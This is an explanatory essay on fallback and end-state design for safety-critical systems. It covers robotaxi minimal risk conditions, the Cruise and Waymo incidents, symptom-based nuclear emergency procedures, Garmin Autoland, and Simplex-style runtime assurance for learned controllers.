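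A car can stop, like a train and unlike an aircraft in flight, but roads have no signals to keep the next vehicle away from a car stopped in its lane.

The engineering association SAE International calls the end state a minimal risk condition in J3016, the standard vocabulary of automated driving. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains this as where the vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the vehicle to this condition.

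BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) shows that the British Standards Institution changed its definition of the term within six months. The January version described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is as low as possible, while the June version describes a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The later wording is more modest and easier to apply, because an engineer can check that a car has stopped but can hardly prove that no other place was safer. Both versions mention only collisions, so a car that blocks the doors of a fire station could satisfy either.

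The newest rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving and a parallel UN Regulation, which the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is weaker than "minimal risk condition" because it means only that the risk has been reduced.

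Neither text binds every country immediately. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates, which the United States, China and others may turn into domestic rules. The parallel regulation, No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, such as Japan and EU members. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of it on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted under their treaty unless more than a fifth object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

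Both texts require a safe fallback but leave much of its design to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum the texts rely more on monitoring after sale and the manufacturer's safety case than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe.

UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, is more specific about time and braking. It requires a person in the driving seat to take over at the system's request. If the person does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting its minimal risk manoeuvre, unless it has a severe fault. It should then aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², about half of what most cars can manage on a dry road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of late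 amendments to the new global regulation, gives the same braking figure for that regulation's fallback.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres during the ten seconds it waits for the person to take over, then another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². It therefore stops more than half a kilometre after the first request. Braking twice as hard would shorten this by about 80 metres, but it would give the driver behind less time to react. The system must keep driving safely while it waits, and it may not be able to if its perception has failed.

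In its original form, Regulation No. 157 had the car stop in its own lane. A stationary car on a motorway is dangerous, though less so than a moving one that nobody is driving. Proposed guidance for the new UN rules describes a car that has fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists the guidance's four examples of where the car might stop, which make different demands on it:

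| Where the car stops | What must still work | What remains dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brakes | Traffic behind may hit it, and it blocks the lane |
| On the shoulder | Brakes, steering and a view of the shoulder | Traffic passes close to anyone who gets out |
| Off the motorway, after the next exit | Nearly everything, perhaps for several minutes | The fault may get worse on the way |
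| In the nearest parking space | Nearly everything, including the ability to find a free space | The fault may get worse during the search |

The safest places to stop are mostly the hardest to reach. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* therefore argues for a hierarchy of end states suited to different degradations, so that a car with a weak battery can look for a parking space while one that has lost its steering stops where it is. This is sensible as long as the car can detect which functions have degraded.

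A fallback policy has to address what happens after the car stops. The ISO standard for these manoeuvres also covers how the car stays stationary, what it signals to people outside and how it resumes driving, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO 23793-1:2024* (2024).

The UN texts are weakest on the safety of other people. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails to. But SAE pointed out in April 2026 that they need not report a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. GlobalAutoRegs notes in its summary of SAE's proposal that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. Yet in the two best-known failures of robotaxi fallbacks, a car did harm on its way to the kerb and a fleet of cars stopped in bad places.

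### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. It hit her and stopped, then started moving again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause of the accident. Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The errors that mattered most for the fallback came later. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit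 her, and was wrong about its own position. Exponent concluded that without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

Cruise's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, explains why the car pulled over. The software had classified the crash as a side collision, and it makes sense for a car to clear the lane after a minor scrape along its side.

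The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching a top speed of 7 miles per hour according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. If the car sped up and slowed down evenly, this lasted about four seconds, which is too short for someone watching remotely to understand the scene and step in. The woman was seriously injured but survived.

This fallback had a reasonable trigger and destination. A car at the kerb is in less danger, and causes less, than one in the middle of the street. But pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software inferred that nobody was from a wrong diagnosis of the crash. The designers had also given the car a better option, which was to stay where it had stopped with its hazard lights on while somebody checked the scene.

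Staying put has risks too, because another driver might hit the stopped car. On a city street at night that risk is usually modest, and it builds up over minutes. Moving off with a person underneath does severe harm within a second or two. After any collision with a person, the car should therefore stay still until there is positive evidence that the space beneath and around it is clear. Detecting no pedestrian isn't enough, since the crash may have left the person where the sensors can't detect them or the software can't recognise them.

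Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after crashes of this kind. The DMV had already suspended its driverless permits, stating in part that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, according to Cruise's own account. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. Exponent's finding that a human driver would have done better is fairly credible, because Cruise commissioned the investigation and might have hoped for a favourable result.

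### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped with their hazard lights blinking. Some were waiting before a junction and did not cross, while others were in the middle of one, and drivers had to swerve around them.

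Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Cars occasionally ask a person at a remote centre to confirm that their choice is safe. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Many cars sent requests at about the same time. Waymo describes a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, which in some cases delayed the answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. City officials were asking residents to stay off the roads, and Waymo paused its service in the area. It directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves.

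For one car on an ordinary day, the confirmation request is a good fallback. The car stands still briefly while a person looks at the camera images, then moves on. The wait is itself an end state, but it is tolerable if it is short.

### When every vehicle needs the same help

A small calculation shows how the same fallback can fail in a large fleet. The figures are invented because Waymo's statement does not give the number of requests or staff, or the waiting times.

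Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 people answering their requests, and each answer takes half a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for an hour between requests, so about seven of the 20 people are busy at any moment and hardly any car has to wait.

When the power fails, each car meets a doubtful junction after every ten minutes of driving. The 20 people can answer at most 40 requests a minute, so once they are all busy, each of the 800 cars gets an answer every 20 minutes. It spends ten of those minutes driving, half a minute being answered and nine and a half minutes waiting.

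In general, let *N* be the number of cars, *c* the number of staff, *s* the time an answer takes and *T* the driving time between requests. When the staff are fully occupied, the wait is

*W* = *N* × *s* / *c* − *T* − *s*

A queue starts to build up steadily when *N* is greater than *c* × (*T* + *s*) / *s*, which here is 420 cars. With the same 20 people, fleets of different sizes would do as follows in the blackout:

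| Cars in the fleet | Cars driving | Cars standing still | Wait before an answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 10 | Almost none |
| 400 | 381 | 19 | Short |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | 9.5 minutes |
| 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 29.5 minutes |

(The table leaves out random bunching of requests, which would add some waiting in the fleet of 400.)

Beyond 420 cars, enlarging the fleet only adds to the number of cars stopped in the street. A company that tested the fallback on one car, or even on 200, would find nothing wrong with it. It could also learn little from smaller outages, because Waymo says its confirmation procedure, which dates from its early deployment, had been effective in those.

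The blackout was a common cause of the requests for help. Twenty people can support 800 cars on an ordinary day because the cars need help at different times, but in a power cut many need it at once.

Alternate airports are a shared resource too. The rules for choosing one mostly consider a single flight at a time, but an airport has room to park only so many aircraft. When the United States closed its airspace on 11 September 2001, 38 airliners landed at Gander in Newfoundland. Gander had a long runway and plenty of space because transatlantic aircraft used to refuel there. No airline had arranged that capacity as part of a fallback.

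### Waymo's changes and its critics' demands

Waymo called the scale of the outage extraordinary and said it was refining its confirmation procedure to suit its current fleet size. It was sending all its cars an update with information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures, more coordination with the city and updated training for first responders.

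In the invented example, if the cars made requests less often, driving for 40 minutes between them, 20 people could support 1,620 cars before a queue built up. Doubling the staff without changing the cars would raise the limit only to 840.

But fewer requests mean more crossings without a human check. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem. Even if none led to a collision, the usual 95 percent bound (three divided by the number of trials) would show only that the true rate was probably below about one in 2,300. A large fleet could make that many crossings in hours. Some of the 7,000 may also have gone well because a person had confirmed them.

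Outside experts wanted more than a software update. In the Reuters analysis *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Roy (2025) reports that experts called for regulation of remote operations and that California's regulators were looking into the incident. In a passage reproduced by the blog funkyweird (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University say that operators should need further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, and should get them only if they have adequate means of handling large-scale failures. Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and said an earthquake would have been a problem.

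Waymo's update addresses power cuts, but that may not be enough. In Koopman's example, an earthquake could block roads, bring down mobile phone masts and fill the streets with people at the same time. Without the masts, a car could not reach the remote centre and might not receive the information about the outage either.

The new UN rules do not yet fill this gap. GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafting group listed remote assistance among the subjects left out of the first versions. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, asked NHTSA for incident reports that state whether a car had started to move to a minimal risk condition and whether a remote human had helped. It also wants independent assessment of manufacturers' safety cases, and mileage figures to compare the incidents with. Incident reports would help after an event, but a regulator deciding whether to let a fleet grow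 from 400 cars to 1,600 needs evidence beforehand.

The operator can be asked for that evidence even though nobody can list every event that might make hundreds of cars ask for help. It can test the worst load by assuming that every car asks at once. In the example, 800 requests at half a minute each, shared among 20 people, take 20 minutes to clear. The operator would then have to show that any car can wait 20 minutes without blocking a junction or a fire engine. A car might do this by asking before it enters the junction and parking if no answer comes within a minute. The operator would also have to run the test with no remote staff, since the cars may be unable to reach them. Koopman and Cummings are right that an operator should pass such a test before its fleet grows, because the fleet can fail even if each car passes its own tests.

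## Writing a fallback that works without a diagnosis

A robotaxi operator can prepare for every car requesting help at once without knowing whether a blackout or an earthquake will cause it. Symptom-based emergency procedures work the same way. They start from what the instruments show, such as a reactor core that is too hot, and give an action for that condition whatever its cause. An event-based procedure is written for a particular event, such as a burst pipe or an engine failure, so somebody has to identify the event before acting.

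Event-based procedures work well when the diagnosis is right, but they can do harm when it is wrong, as they did when the crew of American Airlines Flight 191 mistook a detached engine for an ordinary engine failure. Nuclear operators had the same problem two months earlier.

### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The generators could no longer take enough heat from the water that cools the core, so the pressure of that water rose. A relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down within seconds. Radioactive decay keeps heating a core after shutdown, so the core has to stay under water. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

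A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators then checked the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. The level was high and rising because the water around the core was boiling and steam was pushing water up into the tank. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they cut the emergency flow, and about half the core melted.

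The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that mechanical malfunctions started it and human errors made it much worse. The procedures were also partly to blame. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that workers at the time had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they knew which steps to follow. Even after a correct diagnosis, the procedures helped little if the equipment they called for wasn't working.

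The operators could have protected the core without knowing anything about the valve. They had readings of the water's temperature and pressure, which together show whether it is boiling. If the water around a reactor core is boiling, the core needs more water, whether the water is escaping through a valve, a cracked pipe or something nobody has thought of.

### Six functions in order of importance

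After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up an Action Plan that called for new emergency procedures. Morgenstern, Clausen and colleagues (1981) responded with *Guidelines for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*. The NRC also planned its own calculations to check the methods that reactor manufacturers used to develop the procedures. Utilities shared much of the work through owners' groups, made up of companies whose reactors come from the same manufacturer.

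*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) shows how a plant in Alabama applied the Westinghouse owners' group's guidelines. It starts from the three physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the fuel with its metal cladding, the sealed cooling-water system, and the containment building. It then identifies and ranks six functions that keep these barriers intact.

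| Rank | Function to preserve | What the operators check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeping the nuclear chain reaction stopped | Reactor power and how fast it is rising |
| 2 | Cooling the core | Pressure of the cooling water, and its temperature as it leaves the core |
| 3 | Having somewhere for the heat to go | Pressure and water level in the steam generators, and the backup water supply to them |
| 4 | Keeping the cooling system intact | Pressure and temperatures of the cooling water |
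| 5 | Keeping the containment building intact | Pressure, radiation and water level inside it |
| 6 | Holding the right amount of cooling water | Pressurizer level, and temperature at the top of the reactor vessel |

Controlling the chain reaction comes first because the reaction can produce more heat than the safety systems can remove, which would threaten all three barriers. The pressurizer level, which misled the operators at Three Mile Island, now belongs to the lowest-ranked function. Operators read this level alongside a temperature that can reveal steam at the top of the reactor vessel.

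For each function, the operators work through a short series of yes-or-no questions called a status tree, such as whether reactor power is below 5 percent. The answers lead to one of four colours. Green means the function is satisfied. Yellow means it is not fully satisfied, and operators may act. Orange means a severe challenge that needs prompt action, and red means the function is in jeopardy and operators must act immediately. Every result except green points to a numbered procedure for restoring the function.

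Colour takes priority over rank. Operators deal with all the reds first, in the order of the table, then the oranges and then the yellows. If containment shows red, heat removal through the steam generators shows orange, and the chain reaction shows yellow, operators attend to them in that order, even though the chain reaction has the highest rank.

Twenty pieces of equipment can fail in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a library of event-based procedures could never cover them all. The Farley planners instead needed a complete list of functions, which is easier to check because there are only three barriers and engineers understand what can destroy each of them. The list covers only emergencies in which the operators mean to shut the reactor down, and its ranking accounts only for threats from inside the cooling system and the containment building, since operators can do nothing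 about other threats.

Plants still use diagnosis. An overview by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes procedures in which operators first check that the automatic systems have worked, then follow a fixed logic to identify the situation and choose the matching procedure. At Farley, operators use event-based procedures for accidents the designers anticipated. The status trees are a last line of defence for combinations of failures that those procedures do not cover.

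Procedures that rely on a diagnosis are still worth keeping alongside the fallback. When a tube bursts in a steam generator, for example, radioactive water leaks into the steam system. Operators can isolate the leaking generator if they know which one it is, but might let the leak continue if they only keep the core cool.

### US Airways Flight 1549

A crew can identify an event correctly and still find that the procedure does not fit. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost nearly all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

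The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, turned to the checklist for a failure of both engines, whose title matched the emergency. But Airbus had written it for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew can try several times to restart the engines as the aircraft glides down. It called for 300 knots to attempt a restart, a speed the aircraft could have reached only by diving. The steps for landing on water came near the end, and the crew completed only about a third of the checklist.

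The NTSB's 2010 report found that the crew would have been more likely to finish a checklist written for low altitude. The Board recommended that the FAA require manufacturers of turbine-powered aircraft to develop one. This is sensible but still event-based. It splits one event into two by altitude, and the next crew may face a version that neither checklist covers.

Sullenberger's own first steps were closer to the nuclear method. He started the auxiliary power unit almost immediately, although the checklist put it much later. This secured the electrical supply, which kept the flight computers' stall protection working. The NTSB credited the early start with improving the outcome. A symptom-based checklist for any large loss of thrust could begin the same way: hold a safe gliding speed, secure electrical power, choose a landing place within reach, and try the engines if time remains.

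The flight also shows how a diagnosis can help. The geese had damaged the engines too badly for any restart to work, but the cockpit instruments did not show this. The NTSB found that the crew would not have spent time trying to restart the engines if they had known, and it recommended developing equipment to show pilots when engines are too damaged to restart.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland lands a light aircraft or small jet when the pilot no longer can. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes two automatic triggers, erratic flying and an emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure, each followed by a check for a pilot response. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) adds a third trigger, long inactivity. The system cannot distinguish a heart attack from a lack of oxygen, but the aircraft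 has to land in either case.

Garmin's Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once and the emergency systems engaged automatically. The Civil Aviation Authority explains that the autopilot descends by default to 15,000 feet, or another height set by the manufacturer, and that Autoland takes over if nobody has cancelled the descent. Tracking data in AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* show that the King Air levelled off at 18,000 feet over high ground.

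Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, flew there and stopped on the runway. Nobody needed medical treatment. On the way it repeatedly broadcast "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious. They had chosen to leave Autoland engaged because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure.

The announced diagnosis was wrong, but descending and landing was an appropriate response to the pressure loss whether or not the pilots were awake.

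The wrong announcement caused some confusion. According to radio traffic reported by the aviation news service The Air Current, the pilots could transmit only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled Autoland, so they could not correct the message on the tower's frequency. The tower controller thought the aircraft had no working radio. The FAA initially said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers, in a statement quoted by Good Morning America (2025). AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* later reported that the crew had never been incapacitated. None of this did serious harm, because a loss of cabin pressure would have justified a clear runway and fire engines anyway.

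Garmin could avoid the error by changing the wording. Autoland's first message says only that the aircraft has activated an emergency landing system, which is true whatever the cause, but the next message adds the diagnosis. "Cabin pressure lost, no pilot input" would have been correct and given the controllers more information.

The diagnosis matters more to the case for certifying the system. The Air Current reports that Garmin and the FAA assumed an incapacitated crew, which allowed lower reliability standards than those for automatic landing on airliners. Suppose, as an invented example, that Autoland fails on one emergency landing in 100. It would then reduce the risk of a crash from near certainty to 1 percent for passengers with an unconscious pilot, but increase it tenfold for two capable pilots who would crash once in 1,000 such emergencies.

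That does not show that the King Air's pilots chose badly. They faced several dangers at once, a pilot short of oxygen may not notice the shortage, and they could disconnect the system at any time. But they may have lacked information they needed to supervise it. Autoland cannot go around, so if a vehicle had been on the runway, the pilots would have had to notice it and take over in the last few seconds. The manual's supplement on Autoland does not mention this limitation.

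Autoland also depends on much of the aircraft still working:

- Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, warns that it may not function after a mechanical fault, if fuel runs out or if something blocks the flight controls. It would have been no help to Flight 1549.
- It needs the autothrottle and the motor that controls the aircraft's pitch, according to Twin & Turbine (2019). It can manage without the radar altimeter by using GPS for height, and it can land without automatic brakes.
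- If it loses the GPS signal, the FAA says, it flies straight ahead and does not attempt to land until the signal returns.
- It cannot see other aircraft or avoid them.

Garmin told AIN that the system performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event (*Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market*, 2026). *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counts only one recorded activation in a real emergency. A single success shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test, but gives very little evidence of how often it will. Garmin's trials, which had included 800 flights in one type of aircraft by spring 2019, provide better evidence.

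### When a diagnosis is worth having

A symptom-based procedure depends on accurate measurements. If the instruments at Three Mile Island had given false temperatures, a rule to add water whenever the core was boiling would not have worked. Planners can allow for errors of a known size. *Critical Safety Function Status Trees*, a procedure from the Salem plant in New Jersey, gives operators two tables for judging how far the cooling water is from boiling. One is for normal conditions in the containment building, and the other is for adverse conditions, in which heat and radiation can make instruments less accurate. No such table exists for a camera-based detector in an unfamiliar scene, because nobody knows how large its errors are.

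Two symptoms can also call for opposite actions. Cold water protects an overheating core, but it can crack a reactor vessel that years of radiation have made brittle. The Farley ranking puts core cooling ahead of the cooling system's integrity when both are the same colour. If integrity is red and core cooling is only orange, integrity comes first. Operators therefore don't have to settle the conflict under pressure, but they depend on planners having set the boundaries between colours correctly years before.

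A general response still usually gives up something that a correct diagnosis would have kept. The King Air stopped on the runway, and controllers expected the airport to stay closed for at least half an hour. Pilots who knew that only the pressurisation had failed might have landed and taxied clear.

Whether to act on a diagnosis depends on how likely it is to be right. Let *q* be that probability. Let *a* be the cost of the specific response when the diagnosis is right, *b* its cost when the diagnosis is wrong, and *s* the cost of the general response. If *b* is the largest of the three and *a* the smallest, acting on the diagnosis is better when

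*q* > (*b* − *s*) / (*b* − *a*)

If *a* is 1, *s* is 3 and *b* is 50, the diagnosis must be correct about 96 percent of the time. If the general response is worse, with *s* at 10, about 82 percent is enough.

Experienced operators can often diagnose a burst pipe when the readings are familiar. An engineer with only a few seconds almost certainly can't work out why a drone's obstacle detector is behaving strangely. For the drone, the better rule is to slow down and land whenever there is an alarm, provided that its speed and height sensors still work and the ground below is clear.

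## Putting a verified backup behind a learned controller

Engineers can't verify the neural network that normally steers a drone, but they can verify a backup routine for slowing down and landing, because it is short and works the same way every time. That may be enough if the drone uses a design called the Simplex architecture, in which the network stays in control only while the backup could still take over and keep the drone safe.

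Simplex dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to try new control software on working machinery without risking an accident. The best-known account is Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The design combines a high-performing but unverified nominal controller, a simpler verified backup, and a decision module that contains the monitor and the switch. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, describes the result as having the safety of the backup and the features of the nominal controller.

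Software that only handles data can use the same idea easily because it can discard a bad result. For example, a computer can run a fast but untested sorting program, check whether the result is in order, and run a slow, proven program if it isn't. A drone can't undo a turn into a wall, so its monitor has to check each command before the motors carry it out.

### One control cycle

For example, a warehouse robot might be driving towards a wall at 3 m/s with a backup that only brakes, at 2 m/s². The robot needs *v*²/4 metres to stop from a speed of *v*, so its recoverable set contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away. At 3 m/s, that distance is 2.25 metres.

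Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The sensors measure the robot's speed and its distance from the wall.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the robot's speed and distance after a tenth of a second of that command.
4. The monitor checks whether the backup could still stop the robot from there.
5. If it could, the command goes to the motors. If it couldn't, the backup brakes.

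When the robot is 2.6 metres from the wall, the learned controller proposes to hold its speed. That would bring the robot to 2.3 metres, which leaves enough room to stop, so the monitor allows it. In the next cycle, the same proposal would bring the robot to 2.0 metres. The monitor rejects it, the backup brakes from 2.3 metres, and the robot stops 5 centimetres from the wall.

### The guarantee and its premises

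Engineers prove by induction that the robot never hits the wall. They show that it starts in a recoverable state and that each cycle takes it from one recoverable state to another.

Let *R* be the recoverable set, *x* the present state and *u* the proposed command. Let *w* be any disturbance within an assumed limit, such as a slight slope, and let *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) be the state one cycle later. If *x* is in *R*, there are two cases:

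- *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *R* for every permitted *w*. The monitor allows *u*, and the next state is recoverable.
- *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is outside *R* for some permitted *w*. The backup acts instead. Since *x* is in *R*, the backup can keep the robot safe from there, so the next state is again recoverable.

Every state in *R* is also in the safe set, so the robot never breaks a safety limit. This is true however the learned controller chose *u*, even if it chose at random.

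It does depend on the rest of the system. In each row below, one premise fails just as the backup starts to brake at what the monitor takes to be 2.3 metres:

| Premise | How it fails | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the robot is correct | The brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, which the model leaves out | 1.0 m/s |
| Disturbances stay within the assumed limit | Another robot bumps it from behind, raising its speed to 3.3 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
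| The measurements are accurate | The distance sensor reads 20 cm too far | 0.8 m/s |
| The backup has enough authority | A heavy load halves the braking | 2.1 m/s |

Engineers can allow for each of these if they think of it. For example, they could add the slow brakes to the model and require 2.55 metres instead of 2.25. The robot would then stop safely, but the monitor would intervene earlier on every approach to a wall.

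### Computing the recoverable set

The braking robot needs only a formula taught in school. Most machines have more variables, so engineers usually have to settle for a set that they can prove correct but that is smaller than the true one.

One method uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that behaves like energy. The number is zero at the backup's target state, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the backup is in control. A system that starts below a given level therefore stays below it. Engineers look for the highest level below which every state is safe. The states below that level belong to the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup returns the system to its target.

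The usual function is *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where engineers choose the matrix *P*, and the resulting region is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in more dimensions. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that a standard calculation can produce both the backup and the monitor if the machine's equations and limits are linear. No direct method exists for nonlinear ones.

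An ellipse often fits the true recoverable set badly, and the monitor treats every state outside the ellipse as unrecoverable. Suppose engineers could prove only that the warehouse robot brakes at 1 m/s². At 3 m/s, the monitor would then require a stopping distance of 4.5 metres, twice what the robot needs, and would take over from a good controller too early. The robot would be safe, but in a crowded warehouse the backup might control it most of the time.

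Reachability analysis can certify more of the true set. Engineers take a small box of starting states and compute a region guaranteed to contain every path the system could follow from it under the backup. If the region stays within the safety limits and ends near the target, the whole box is recoverable. If it doesn't, they split the box and try again. The computed region is always somewhat too large because the computer must enclose curved shapes in simpler ones, and the excess grows with each time step.

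In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues combined the two methods for a delivery robot that follows a path. They first found an ellipse in which the backup is stable, then used reachability to find other states that lead into it. They did this for 24 settings of the backup. Analysing one setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop, although the robot's state had only two variables: sideways distance from the path and heading error.

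Verification gets much harder with more variables. With a grid of 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check only the states that the system could reach in the near future, while it is running.

The monitor checks a barrier function, which is negative at every unsafe state and, if valid, stays at or above zero once it starts there. The function may be a neural network, so it can be wrong at some states. The check also has to finish in time. If a vehicle takes three seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every tenth of a second, each check must look 3.2 seconds ahead and finish in less than a tenth of a second. The extra 0.2 seconds cover the time before the next result is ready.

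### Checking a plan, or changing the command

The original Simplex requires a backup verified in advance, which rules out many good controllers. Mehmood and colleagues propose Black-Box Simplex, which removes this requirement by checking a complete escape plan in every cycle.

The backup, which may also be a neural network, receives the learned controller's command and plans how to continue safely from it. For the warehouse robot, the plan might be "hold speed for a tenth of a second, then brake until stopped". The monitor checks the plan by simulation, or by reachability analysis if there are disturbances. If the plan is safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and the system carries out the plan's first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system follows the plan stored in the previous cycle.

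The induction is now over plans. The first stored plan is safe, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so a safe plan is always available. Mehmood and colleagues applied this to 15 simulated F-16s flying across a circle, using neural networks to avoid collisions. Two aircraft collided when the networks had direct control, but with the monitor, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

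Jäger and colleagues object that such checks may miss their deadlines on a small computer. A missed deadline only makes the system follow the stored plan, which weakens the objection, but frequent misses would keep interrupting a good controller. The simulation is also only as accurate as its model of the aircraft.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control. Neural Simplex, an earlier variant, returns it to the neural network once the system has recovered, a step called reverse switching. The network may then repeat its mistake in the same place. The induction argument would still hold, but a robot could repeatedly drive at a wall and brake until someone moved it.

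A safety filter alters an unsafe command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues contrast its gradual intervention with the abrupt switch in Simplex. Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling at 3 m/s, 2.6 metres from the wall, and its learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². Simplex would reject the command and brake. A filter would apply the largest acceleration that leaves enough room to stop, about 0.3 m/s².

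Filters therefore interfere less, but they must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. Jäger and colleagues point out that the problem may have no solution when limits conflict, and that small changes near the edge of the safe region can make the filter switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. They also consider blending the two controllers' commands, which gives smoother motion but can be worse than using either controller alone. For example, if one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, averaging their commands causes a collision.

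### Learning when to switch

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a monitor to decide when to switch a simulated six-rotor drone to its backup, which stopped the rotors and opened a parachute. The drone had to stay inside a box of airspace around its planned route. Without intervention, random winds pushed it out of the box on about a quarter of flights.

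The learned rule decided when to open the parachute from the drone's speed, the wind and the distance to the edge in each direction. The obvious trigger, a fixed distance from the edge, is unreliable because a drone drifting slowly along the edge may be in no danger, while it may already be too late for one flying straight at it in a tailwind. The rule combined its inputs in a weighted sum so that people could inspect it, which would have been much harder with a neural network.

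Training penalized the drone 1 for leaving the box and a smaller amount, α, for opening the parachute. If α is 0.1, opening it is worthwhile when the chance of leaving the box is above roughly 10 percent. At first, the system learned to open the parachute on every flight. Reinforcement learning tries actions at random, and a drone can't continue its flight after opening the parachute. If one step in 100 is random and half of those steps open the parachute, fewer than one flight in 100 lasts 1,000 steps. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting training with flights that used the fixed-distance rule.

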